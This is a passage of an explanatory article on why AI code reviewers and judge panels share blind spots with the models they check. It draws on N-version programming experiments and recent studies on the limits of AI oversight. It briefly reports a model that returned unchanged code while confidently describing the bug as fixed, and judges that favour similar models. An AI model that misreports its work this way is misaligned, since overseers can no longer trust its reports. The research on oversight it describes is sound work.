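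The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, against 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli also simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes, and they were right on about 94%. All nine real judges were wrong together on 51 pairs, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. On the 319 pairs where they were unanimous, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

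The result held when Kohli reworded the instructions or used other datasets. Asking the models to reason step by step made it slightly worse, with an effective number of 1.94. Weighting the votes more cleverly gained little, because a voting rule can't supply information that none of the votes contain.

Human panels scored higher, with 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three datasets with human labels, against 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. But the method favors people in two ways. Kohli drew ten labels at random for each item from the pool of a hundred, rather than following the same ten people across all the items. This keeps the correlation that comes from some items being harder than others, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, but removes any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes. The correct answers were also the majority view of that same pool. People may well be more independent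 of one another than these models are, but the study doesn't establish by how much.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a weaker correlation in a different panel. Five smaller models with downloadable weights, each used with two kinds of prompt, served as ten judges and picked the better of two responses. The mean correlation on 1,133 pairs was 0.206, so the ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones. Counting every vote as separate evidence can therefore make a difference between two systems look more certain than it is. In up to 28% of their comparisons, doing so produced a statistically significant result when a test that counted each pair of responses once did not.

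The effective number of judges measures how much separate information a panel provides, and Hossain and colleagues warn against reading 3.51 as a prediction of accuracy. In their results, a few good judges that tend to make the same errors can still be right more often than a larger panel with more varied errors. Three leading models from different companies amounted to only 1.41 effective judges, but their majority was right on 93.3% of 400 pairs. A mixed panel of eleven amounted to 3.83 and was right on 91.5%.

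The average correlation among judges can fall even as the panel becomes less reliable. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers on up to 20% of pairs so that a group of judges with a known bias towards one answer position would be wrong together. The panel's decisions became less reliable, but the correlation among the votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. The judges outside the biased group often disagreed with it, which lowered the average, but the group was large enough to win the vote.

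The average can also hide large differences between kinds of error. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied a training method in which a model answers each problem several times and a checker marks every answer. Eight marks on one problem were worth only 1.70 independent ones. But the checker's errors were almost uncorrelated when it only had to deal with formatting, such as a unit after a number, while the correlations were 0.38 to 0.69 when it had to interpret fractions, roots or other structure. A software team might likewise find that its reviewers' misses are nearly independent for typos but heavily correlated for misunderstandings of the payment rules.

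### From judging panels to code review

Kohli says the correlation may be different in code review, and there are good reasons to expect that. A judge on these panels picks from two or three answers, while a reviewer must find and explain a fault that could be anywhere in a change. A reviewer can also run the code, which may reveal an error that no model would notice by reading.

The studies also measured judges doing the same job, which is closer to comparing two reviewers than to comparing an author model with a reviewer. The correlation between an author model and a reviewer might be higher or lower. The 67% miss rate at the start of this section is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for any real system.

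Review also has an advantage over a panel that decides by majority, where eight wrong judges outvote one that is right. In a review, one well-supported finding can be enough to stop a merge, so a fault escapes only if every reviewer misses it. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of the author model's faults, and their misses have a correlation of 0.391. Both miss 0.04 + 0.391 × 0.16 = 10.3% of the faults. This is far more than the 4% they would both miss if their misses were independent, but adding the second reviewer still cuts the number of escaped faults almost in half. A correlated reviewer could therefore be worth adding, even though Kohli's panels did little or no better than their best member. The drawback is more false alarms, since any reviewer can raise one.

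The panel studies show that models from different companies can have strongly correlated errors, so three AI approvals on a pull request may be weaker evidence than they look.

Researchers still dispute how much of the correlation comes from shared weaknesses and how much from hard questions. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed, and found that it explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, or 13.5% with a finer measure. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) instead inferred difficulty from the models' results on two large sets of multiple-choice questions. After they adjusted for difficulty, much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

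Both findings can be right, because a question can be easy for people but hard for nearly every model. Whether we call such a question difficult or a shared blind spot depends partly on how we define difficulty. Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any correlation.

If the author model and the reviewer both fail on 6.7% of tasks, customers receive those faults whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects what a team should do about them. If an engineer or a test readily finds the faults that both models miss, the tasks are not hard for everyone, and adding that kind of check will probably help more than adding another model. If nothing else finds them either, breaking the tasks into simpler ones may work better.

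## Checking the specification and tests that both rely on

An AI reviewer usually checks a change against test results and a specification, meaning any statement of what the program should do. At the online shop, the specification is the engineer's request and the rules in the instruction file. A fault in the specification can mislead both models, as in the example of the forgotten discount codes, but both can also make the same mistake when reading a correct specification.

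Suppose the request is for the shop to accept returns "within 30 days of delivery", but the author model's code counts from the order date. A customer orders on 1 March, receives the parcel on 10 March and asks for a refund on 5 April. The code refuses because 35 days have passed since the order, although only 26 have passed since delivery. The author model misread a clear request, so a reviewer can catch the mistake by comparing the code with the request. If the request had specified only "within 30 days", the code would not contradict it, and only someone who knew the shop's policy could tell whether the code was right.

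Engineers have studied shared mistakes like these since the late 1970s, when some of them began asking several teams to write the same program.

### N-version programming

N-version programming, which Eckhardt and Lee analyzed, decides each output by a vote among separately written versions of a program. If one of three versions is wrong, the other two can outvote it.

The idea comes from hardware, where a spare part helps because two parts rarely wear out at the same moment. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that software might not behave the same way. Programs fail because of design mistakes, not wear, and two programmers can make the same mistake. People hoped that programmers working separately would make different mistakes. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or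 more of them fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

By the mid-1980s, real systems relied on this hope. The Airbus A310 ran two different programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed. Some supporters also wanted to reduce the work of testing by running both programs on a huge number of inputs and counting an output as correct whenever the two agreed. A team that takes an AI reviewer's agreement as proof that the code is right makes much the same assumption.

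### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether three of the points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the screening wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them.

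Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference. Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 of the million inputs.

To test for independence, they used each program's own failure rate to calculate how often two or more programs should fail on the same input by chance:

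P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

The paper doesn't print the expected number, but Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts it at 127 of the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, about 100 standard deviations higher, when 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

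A shared teacher or textbook doesn't explain this, because the common faults affected programs from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them can be 180 degrees as well as zero. Knight and Leveson believed that none of the common faults came from an ambiguity or gap in the specification, which an earlier experiment had already helped to debug. The students had apparently found the same things hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

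Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used a small problem and a casual development process. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also said that the UCLA study their critics cited had counted identical faults and had not tested for independence. A vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which different faults can also cause. Researchers in a NASA-led experiment with twenty programs did test for independence, and rejected it.

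The reply also shows that voting had worked fairly well. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million, while a vote among three failed on about 40. But the programs' published failure rates imply that a vote would have failed on only about one per million if the failures had been independent. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the vote's failure rate by a factor of nearly forty. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence in systems on which lives depend, because the required failure rates are too low to measure.

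### The same experiment with coding agents

In June 2026, Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They gave the original specification, word for word, to 23 combinations of a coding tool and a model. Each combination wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 programs. Of these, 48 passed the 200-test screening. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required file, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer.

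| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main test | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | about 700 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more should fail, if independent | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more did fail | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but that doesn't show that agents write more reliable code than professionals. Shape of Code notes that people in later experiments also had much lower error rates than the 1986 students.

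Using a different agent or programming language often did not change which inputs caused failures. Of 158 pairs of faulty programs by different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 81 of 146 pairs in different languages.

### A bad specification or a hard problem

Most of the common failures came from two of the fifteen conditions, numbers 9 and 14, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. This requires finding the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many agents calculated the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

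The two circles can differ greatly in size. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) form a long, flat triangle. A circle of radius 5 contains them all, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the limit is 6, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't. When no angle of the triangle is larger than 90 degrees, the two circles are identical, so the faulty program often gives the right answer.

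Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, but this seems to overstate its role in the errors on the circle conditions. The original text asks for three points that "cannot be contained within or on a circle" of the given radius, and it never mentions a circle through the points. The sentence is clear, but the geometry is easy to get wrong. A warning about flat triangles might have helped, but the sentence itself contains no error that a proofreader could have found.

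Conditions 3 and 10, by contrast, expose a real fault in the specification, because an agent could follow the glossary and still write a program that counts as wrong. Both conditions concern the angle formed by three points, which the glossary allows programmers to measure either clockwise or counterclockwise. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic. But the specification requires programmers to compare numbers using only six significant digits, and in borderline cases the two directions then give different answers. Programs by one of Google's models measured the angle in the opposite direction from the reference program and failed.

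When a specification is ambiguous, separate readers will sometimes interpret it differently, so a disagreement between two programs, or between an author model and a reviewer, is a reason to ask whoever wrote the request what they meant. If everyone makes the same mistake in geometry, there will be no disagreement to notice, and the team needs something that already contains the right answer, such as a worked example with a flat triangle.

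More random testing is a slow way to find such mistakes. A typical program with the circumcircle fault failed on roughly 420 inputs in a million, so it had a 92% chance of passing the 200 screening tests. A reviewer that runs a few hundred random inputs without a failure has learned little about rare cases, but it can expose this fault with one well-chosen flat triangle.

### How much voting still helps

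Ron and colleagues also tested voting in all 17,296 possible trios of the 48 programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of the trios never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They see this as strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful, since agents can now produce extra versions cheaply.

The average makes voting look somewhat more effective than it was, because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures by single programs. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. A vote among three programs easily overrules one bad program whose mistakes are its own, but it can't correct a mistake that two of them share. The worst trios still failed on 419 inputs.

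In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) found smaller benefits. They had twelve models solve 224 contest-style programming problems in five languages, using three styles of prompt, and kept only the programs that passed three basic tests. A program counted as reliable if it passed every remaining test for its problem. Voting among three programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, 43% of the gain that independent failures would have given. When all three programs came from the same model, the figure was 27%. Changing the prompt or the programming language mattered much less than changing the model.

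Even the most reliable pair of models scored only 0.97 in votes among three programs, below the 0.98 that the better of the two scored on its own. Adding a weaker model can lower a vote's score.

Nogueira and colleagues measured how many standard deviations two programs' shared failures were above chance. This score averaged 2.04 on ordinary inputs and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. The increase fits the idea that programs fail together where a problem is hardest. But the score also grows with the number of tests, and each problem had about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones, so the correlation may have risen much less than the score.

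The contest problems have precise descriptions and a single correct behaviour, so vague specifications can't explain the overlap. The researchers read roughly 650 of the partly correct programs and found that programs failing on different inputs often shared the same misunderstanding. In one problem about shapes on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, mostly because they relied on overall measurements such as the grid's size and ignored how its contents were arranged.

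### From a second program to a review

A reviewer reads the author's program instead of writing a second one, which can make the reviewer's errors either more or less like the author's than a separate programmer's would be.

The reviewer may do worse because the code suggests an answer. An agent that starts from the specification might think of the smallest circle, while a reviewer that sees a tidy calculation of the circumcircle may only check that the formula is correct. But the reviewer has the advantage of only needing to find a case where the method fails, rather than invent a method, and it can put all its effort into the few lines that matter.

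Experiments on test writing show both effects. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) took 318 faulty methods (small units of a program) from real Java projects, along with the corrected versions. They asked eleven models to write tests and ran every test on both versions. A test that passes on the faulty version and fails on the corrected one is misguided, because it checks for the buggy behaviour as if it were intended. A test with the opposite results catches the bug.

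One method was supposed to report whether two pieces of text have the same contents, but a bug made it give the wrong answer when the program stored them in different forms. A model that read the faulty code wrote a test that required this wrong answer.

The table shows how often this happened, averaged over the models. The third row describes a two-step remedy. The model first looks for mistakes in the code and writes a short description of what the method should do. It then writes tests from that description, with the method's code removed.

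| What the model had when it wrote the tests | Misguided tests | Tests that catch the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | 3.84% | 2.98% |
| Faulty code, with an instruction to look for mistakes first | 3.85% | 3.06% |
| Its own description of the intended behaviour, without the code | 1.91% | 4.98% |
| Corrected code, for comparison | 0.46% | 8.51% |

Telling the models to look for mistakes made almost no difference while they could still see the faulty code. With the code removed, they caught the bug in an average of 87 methods, up from 45, but the share of tests that required behaviour found in neither version also rose slightly, from about 16% to 18%.

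Models can often work out what a method should do even when its code has a bug. Zhao and colleagues read all 636 descriptions that two of the models wrote. One model's descriptions stated the correct behaviour for 62% of the methods and repeated the bug for 15%. For the other model, the figures were 47% and 21%.

The stronger models, which wrote the most useful tests from corrected code, also tended to write the most misguided tests from faulty code. This is perhaps because they are better at working out what code does, and then assume the code is meant to do that.

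Writing tests isn't the same as reviewing, and a reviewer whose only task is to find faults may be harder to mislead. Still, a team could use the two-step method with little extra work. Before opening the code, the reviewer can use the request to write down what the change should do, including in awkward cases. At the shop, a reviewer that had already written "count from delivery" would be less likely to accept code that counts from the order.

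### Tests that repeat the author's misreading

Agents often write the tests for their own code. The same mistake can then get into both, as in the shipping charges example, and the reviewer counts the passing tests as evidence that the code is correct.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect using faulty programs that five models had written for three standard sets of programming tasks, leaving out the faults that were easiest to detect. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests it wrote in a fresh session from the task description alone. The difference was statistically significant for all five models.

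Reading the code makes a tester less effective, even in a fresh session. In another comparison, also in fresh sessions, adding the code to the task description lowered detection by an average of 13 percentage points. Tests written from both were only about 2 points better than tests written from the code alone. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to question and correct their first attempt, did not eliminate the drop in detection.

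Common measures of test quality would not have revealed the problem. Coverage, the share of a program's lines that the tests run, averaged over 95% for every model in both the same conversation and the fresh session. But to find a fault, a test must both run the faulty line and expect the right result. Tests written from the description alone often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently than the others, but they caught more faults, probably because their expected results were more often right. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) also warns that coverage measured on buggy code may be a poor indicator of whether the tests will detect the bug.

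The misreading can also carry over into repairs. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) ran model-written tests on the original buggy program, the model's repair and the developer's correct repair. Nine of the tests passed only on the model's repair, so a reviewer who relied on them would have rejected the correct fix. More often, in 46 cases, the test didn't create the conditions needed to trigger the bug, so it would pass whether or not the bug had been fixed.

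Using a separate tester doesn't remove all shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson argued in their reply that if programmers are likely to make a certain error, the people who write the tests are likely to make it too. Even the better arrangement in Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment missed three quarters of the faults.

### Evidence the author model did not produce

A reviewer can avoid this circularity by using evidence that the author model had no part in producing. The simplest kind is a set of tests that another session writes from the request before seeing any code. In Konstantinou and colleagues' experiment, this worked better than writing tests with the code in view, even when the task descriptions were deliberately vague. But gaps in the request can still lead the tester and the author model to make the same error. If the request says only "within 30 days", for example, both may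 guess the same wrong starting date.

The content of the specification matters more than the number of tests. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026), a model wrote small Python functions from short requests that left out many details. A second model then wrote tests without seeing the code. When it had the missing rules in a plain paragraph, its tests caught 27 of 30 bugs, and when it had them as a checklist, its tests caught all 30. When it planned its tests from the short request alone, they caught 2. Doubling the number of tests written without the rules barely helped, and even eight separate sets of them combined caught far fewer bugs than the tests written with the rules.

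The rules also prevented false alarms. Tests written without them rejected a third of the programs that were already correct, while tests based on the rules rejected none. But the rules made no difference on problems where the algorithm was the hard part, so they would probably not have prevented the circumcircle mistake.

The tester had information that the model writing the code lacked, because that model never saw the full rules. In most repositories, two models sharing a workspace would read the same specification, so the gain would probably be smaller. The experiment also depended on the rules being right. Its main lesson for the shop is that someone should write down the awkward cases, since neither model can be relied on to guess them.

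#### Running the code

A reviewer that runs the code can see a crash, or a refund of 40 cents on a $40 purchase, whatever the author model believed. But the reviewer still has to know which inputs to try and what the result should be. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) replaced developers' changes to open-source projects with model-written ones and ran the projects' own tests. Many of the new versions passed, but the researchers inspected all 212 changes by hand and found that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code. In some cases the model had returned the old code unchanged, and in one of these GPT-4o confidently described the bug as fixed.

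For a small piece of risky code, a team can use N-version programming as a test. A second model writes the function from the same request, and a script runs both versions on many inputs and lists the differences. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, a faulty program paired at random with another would have had a 57% chance (27 in 47) of being paired with one that never failed, and enough inputs would then have exposed the fault. A difference gives the reviewer a specific case to investigate, though it doesn't show which version is wrong. Agreement doesn't prove that the code is correct, because both versions may share a mistake.

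#### Asking a person to confirm the specification

A person can reveal what the shop's owner wanted but never wrote down, which a second program or a fresh set of tests can't do. Confirming a few examples also takes much less time than reading sixty lines of code. For instance, the engineer might read "Ordered 1 March, delivered 10 March, returned 5 April: refund." If the author model has misunderstood the policy, its example will say "no refund" instead, and the engineer is likely to notice.

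This check works best before the author model starts, because the approved examples can then serve as tests that the model is not allowed to change. It covers only the cases that someone thought to include, and a hurried engineer may approve an incorrect example. It also takes more work than it seems to. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that tests caught more faults when their expected results were derived from a written description, but the tests were still not reliable, and people still had to put considerable effort into checking those results.

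For critical software, a team can have two people specify the same program separately. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project that did this in a formal language, one precise enough for mathematical analysis, and checked that the two specifications agreed before any programming began. Another project used three specifications, each in a different language, but one person wrote them all, so any misunderstanding of the problem could have gone into all three. A team that asks one model to restate a request in several formats runs the same risk.

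#### Proofs and other mechanical checks

A formal check proves mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input, which no number of tests can do. For example, it could prove that the shop never refunds more than the customer paid. The program that checks the proof applies fixed rules, so it won't overlook a gap because the code looks familiar. But the proof covers only the stated property. If the author model writes the property as "never refund more than the list price", the proof can be valid even if customers who used a discount code are refunded more than they paid. A person should therefore read the property, even if nobody needs to read the proof.

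Similar checks are possible for documents. Kadaboina (2026) proposes in *Pramāṇa* that agents attach a record to each important claim, so that a program can fetch the source and confirm that a number or quotation matches it. Kadaboina notes that the check can confirm that a medical report gives the laboratory's figure correctly, but not that the diagnosis is right. The check also cannot detect errors in the source. If the shop's help page and its refund code both cite the same outdated policy, every citation will match.

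## Choosing the model that reviews

The online shop's reviewer can be another session of the author model, a different model from the same developer, or a model from another developer. The shop also has to decide how strong the reviewer should be, since most developers sell small, cheap models alongside large ones. None of these choices corrects a false line in the instruction file or a vague request. A different model can help only with errors that come from the author model itself, such as its outdated assumption that the payment provider rejects duplicate requests.

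A good reviewer finds many faults and makes different mistakes from the author model, but a team may not be able to get both. In the earlier example, a reviewer that fails on 20% of tasks and has a correlation of 0.39 with the author model misses 67% of the author model's faults. Suppose the shop replaces it with a weaker outside model that fails on half of all tasks. If the outside model's errors are independent of the author model's, it misses 50% of the faults and is the better reviewer. But if the correlation is 0.2, it misses 80% and is the worse one. The right choice therefore depends on how different the models' mistakes are.

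### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. Most of their data came from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Stanford's HELM (71 models and 14,042 questions) and one run by the company Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

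When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question has three wrong options, so models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the models matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, but accuracy made a bigger difference on HELM. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If both were one standard deviation more accurate than average, this rose to about 74%. Coming from the same company added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared underlying architecture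 about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added about 5.

Choosing a reviewer from a different company also doesn't guarantee a different model. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between them.

The 60% covers only the questions that both models got wrong and doesn't measure how many there were, so it is not a miss rate. It still matters for review, because a reviewer that would have made the same mistake as the author model will probably judge the code correct. A reviewer that would have made a different mistake may at least detect that the code differs from what it would have written. Code can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so two models' mistakes may match less often when they write programs.

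### A similarity measure that corrects for accuracy

Counting how often two models agree makes good models look alike, because they agree whenever both are right. If two models are each right on 90% of questions and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% of questions by chance.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, introduced a measure that removes this effect. They call it chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

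CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

It is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 when they agree as much as possible. Unlike phi, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. For questions with m options, the chance agreement is therefore

a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) ÷ (m − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the two models' accuracies. The last part is the chance that both are wrong and happen to pick the same wrong option.

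Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly. Both are right on 850 and both are wrong on 50. By chance, they would agree on 0.81 + 0.01 ÷ 3, or 81.3%, of the questions. If their wrong answers match on all 50 questions, they agree on 90% of the questions, and CAPA is (0.900 − 0.813) ÷ (1 − 0.813) = 0.46. If none of the wrong answers match, they agree on 85%, and CAPA is 0.20. Phi is 0.44 in both cases, because it depends only on whether each model was right.

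The full measure also accounts for the models' confidence. It uses the probability each model gives to every option, and in the chance formula it replaces accuracy with the average probability given to the right answer. If one model gives two options 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, the two models count as nearly alike even though their top answers differ.

Goel and colleagues calculated CAPA for 130 models, comparing each one only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so the researchers don't think difficulty explains the trend. That conclusion depends on the measure of difficulty, as in the dispute over judge panels. But both studies suggest that a team using a leading model as the author can't assume another leading model will make unrelated mistakes.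 Most of the tested models are now old, and neither study measured code review.

### Whether reviewers accept work like their own

Similar models might still be good at catching each other's errors, since checking an answer is a different task from producing one. Goel and colleagues tested this by having nine models each judge, without an answer key, whether 39 models' written answers to difficult questions were correct. They separately measured how similar each judge was to the model it judged, using both models' answers to multiple-choice versions of the questions.

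The largest Qwen2.5 model, acting as a judge, marked 71% of a small Qwen2.5 model's answers as correct but only 67% of a large Llama model's, even though the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Every judge gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to its own, including models from other families. This held even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy, with correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. It doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody can yet make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

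Kim and colleagues show one way it could happen. They had one model act as judge, using its own answers as the key for marking other models. A wrong answer counted as right whenever the judge had made the same mistake. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. Models stronger than the judge scored too low, because the key was wrong on some questions they had answered correctly. A code reviewer can do better by examining the work, but a weak one may similarly object to correct code that it doesn't understand.

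The most direct comparison comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* They tested 37 models on nine sets of problems, including mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Models checked their own answers, those of other models in their family, and those of models from other families. The researchers then calculated the verifier gain:

verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

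In the shop, 900 of every 1,000 changes are correct before review. If the reviewer accepts all 900 and lets 20 of the 100 faulty changes through, 97.8% of the accepted changes are correct, a gain of 7.8 percentage points. If 58 faulty changes get through, as happened with the false instruction file, the gain is only 3.9 points.

Answers usually improved most when a model from a different family checked them, and least when a model checked its own. The more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one accepted the other's wrong answers. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

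Lu and colleagues suggest that strong models gain little from rechecking their own work because they have already checked it. Two model families trained to reason through problems used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for two older families. Any errors left in their answers are ones the model's own checks missed, so the same model has fewer errors it can catch by checking again. The same is probably true of a coding agent that has tested and revised its change before opening a pull request.

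The advantage was also larger for mathematics and logic problems than for factual questions, because checking a fact usually requires already knowing it. A different model may therefore find a mistake in the shop's refund arithmetic, but it can't tell that the payment provider changed its rules last month unless it has learned the new rules or can look them up.

### Song's experiment with a second model

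Song compared same-model and outside reviewers on complete pieces of work. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 artifacts in Korean: ten Python functions or classes, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. The 150 planted errors, five in each artifact, included wrong facts, contradictions, missing functions and problems that would appear only in real use.

The experiment tested ten kinds of review, each three times on every artifact, for a total of 900 sessions. Four kinds used Claude Opus 4.6 itself. The other six used GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without the original request. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors.

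The table compares the four models when each reviewed the artifact in a fresh session without seeing the request. F1 combines the other two columns into one score, which is high only if a reviewer finds many of the errors and reports little else.

| Reviewer | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (same model) | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
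| GPT-5.4 | 39.8% | 27.5% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.3% | 29.2% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.9% | 34.2% | 27.0% |

GPT-5.4 found more of the planted errors than Claude Opus 4.6 did when reviewing its own work, but it also reported more findings that matched no planted error, and its F1 was not significantly higher. Some of those extra findings may have been real errors. Gemini Flash, the weakest outside reviewer, found fewer errors than Claude Opus 4.6 did in a fresh session. Its F1 was about the same as that of Claude Opus 4.6 reviewing in the original conversation, so coming from another developer gave it no visible advantage.

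#### Two reviews instead of one

The comparison of pairs gave a clearer result. The two same-model reviews described earlier found 42.7% of the errors (64 of 150), while the mixed pair, with GPT-5.4 as the outside reviewer, found 56.7% (85), a statistically significant difference.

That is a real improvement, but not evidence of independence. The same-model review in the mixed pair found 56 errors and missed 94, while GPT-5.4 found 64 and missed 86. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed

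(94 ÷ 150) × (86 ÷ 150) = 36%

of the errors, and together they would have found about 64%, or 96 errors. They actually found 85, because 35 of the errors they caught were the same. The phi for their misses was about 0.31.

The gain may also have little to do with using two different models. GPT-5.4's single review found 64 errors, as many as the two same-model reviews found together. Song then compared the mixed pair with two reviews by GPT-5.4, on the 29 artifacts for which both sessions had worked. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of about 4 percentage points that was not significant (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3). The experiment can't show whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was different or because it was better at finding these errors.

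Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

#### How far to trust the result

Song was the study's only author, and nobody independently checked the list of errors or the program that matched the findings to it. The same-model results have no raw output to check, because another session copied the findings into files. In one of those runs, which Song excluded, 92% of the descriptions appeared word for word in the script that created the files. The matching program may also have favoured the outside models, because it compared keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of the 30 same-model reviews in the main comparison were in English.

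The study is also a limited test of shared blind spots. According to the study's logs, Claude Opus 4.6 planted the errors itself when asked to, so it presumably knew they were mistakes. A real blind spot is an error the model doesn't recognise, so a same-model reviewer could do worse on the author model's real errors than it did here.

Song tested the idea on real errors, using published data on wrong answers by GPT-4 and Llama 2. Replacing one of two same-model reviews with a review by Claude 3 Opus raised the share of wrong answers caught by only 0.5 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Mixing models raised the share caught for GPT-4's answers but lowered it for Llama 2's. The reviewers only had to say whether an answer contained an error, and all the models dated from early 2024 or before, so the test doesn't settle what would happen with current coding agents.

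Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among programs also helped more when it mixed models. But overall, the evidence suggests that the errors a different model misses are only partly different from those the first model misses, and far from independent of them.

### Strength and effort

A reviewer's strength depends partly on its level of effort, which many current models let the user set. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested Anthropic's Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 (largest to smallest) at three effort levels. Each model reviewed the same 90 changes to Django, a framework for building websites. Various coding agents had written the changes, all of which passed the original tests. Stricter tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could run code but not see the stricter tests.

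| Model | Wrong changes accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Average cost of a high-effort review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | $0.120 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | $0.047 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | $0.008 |

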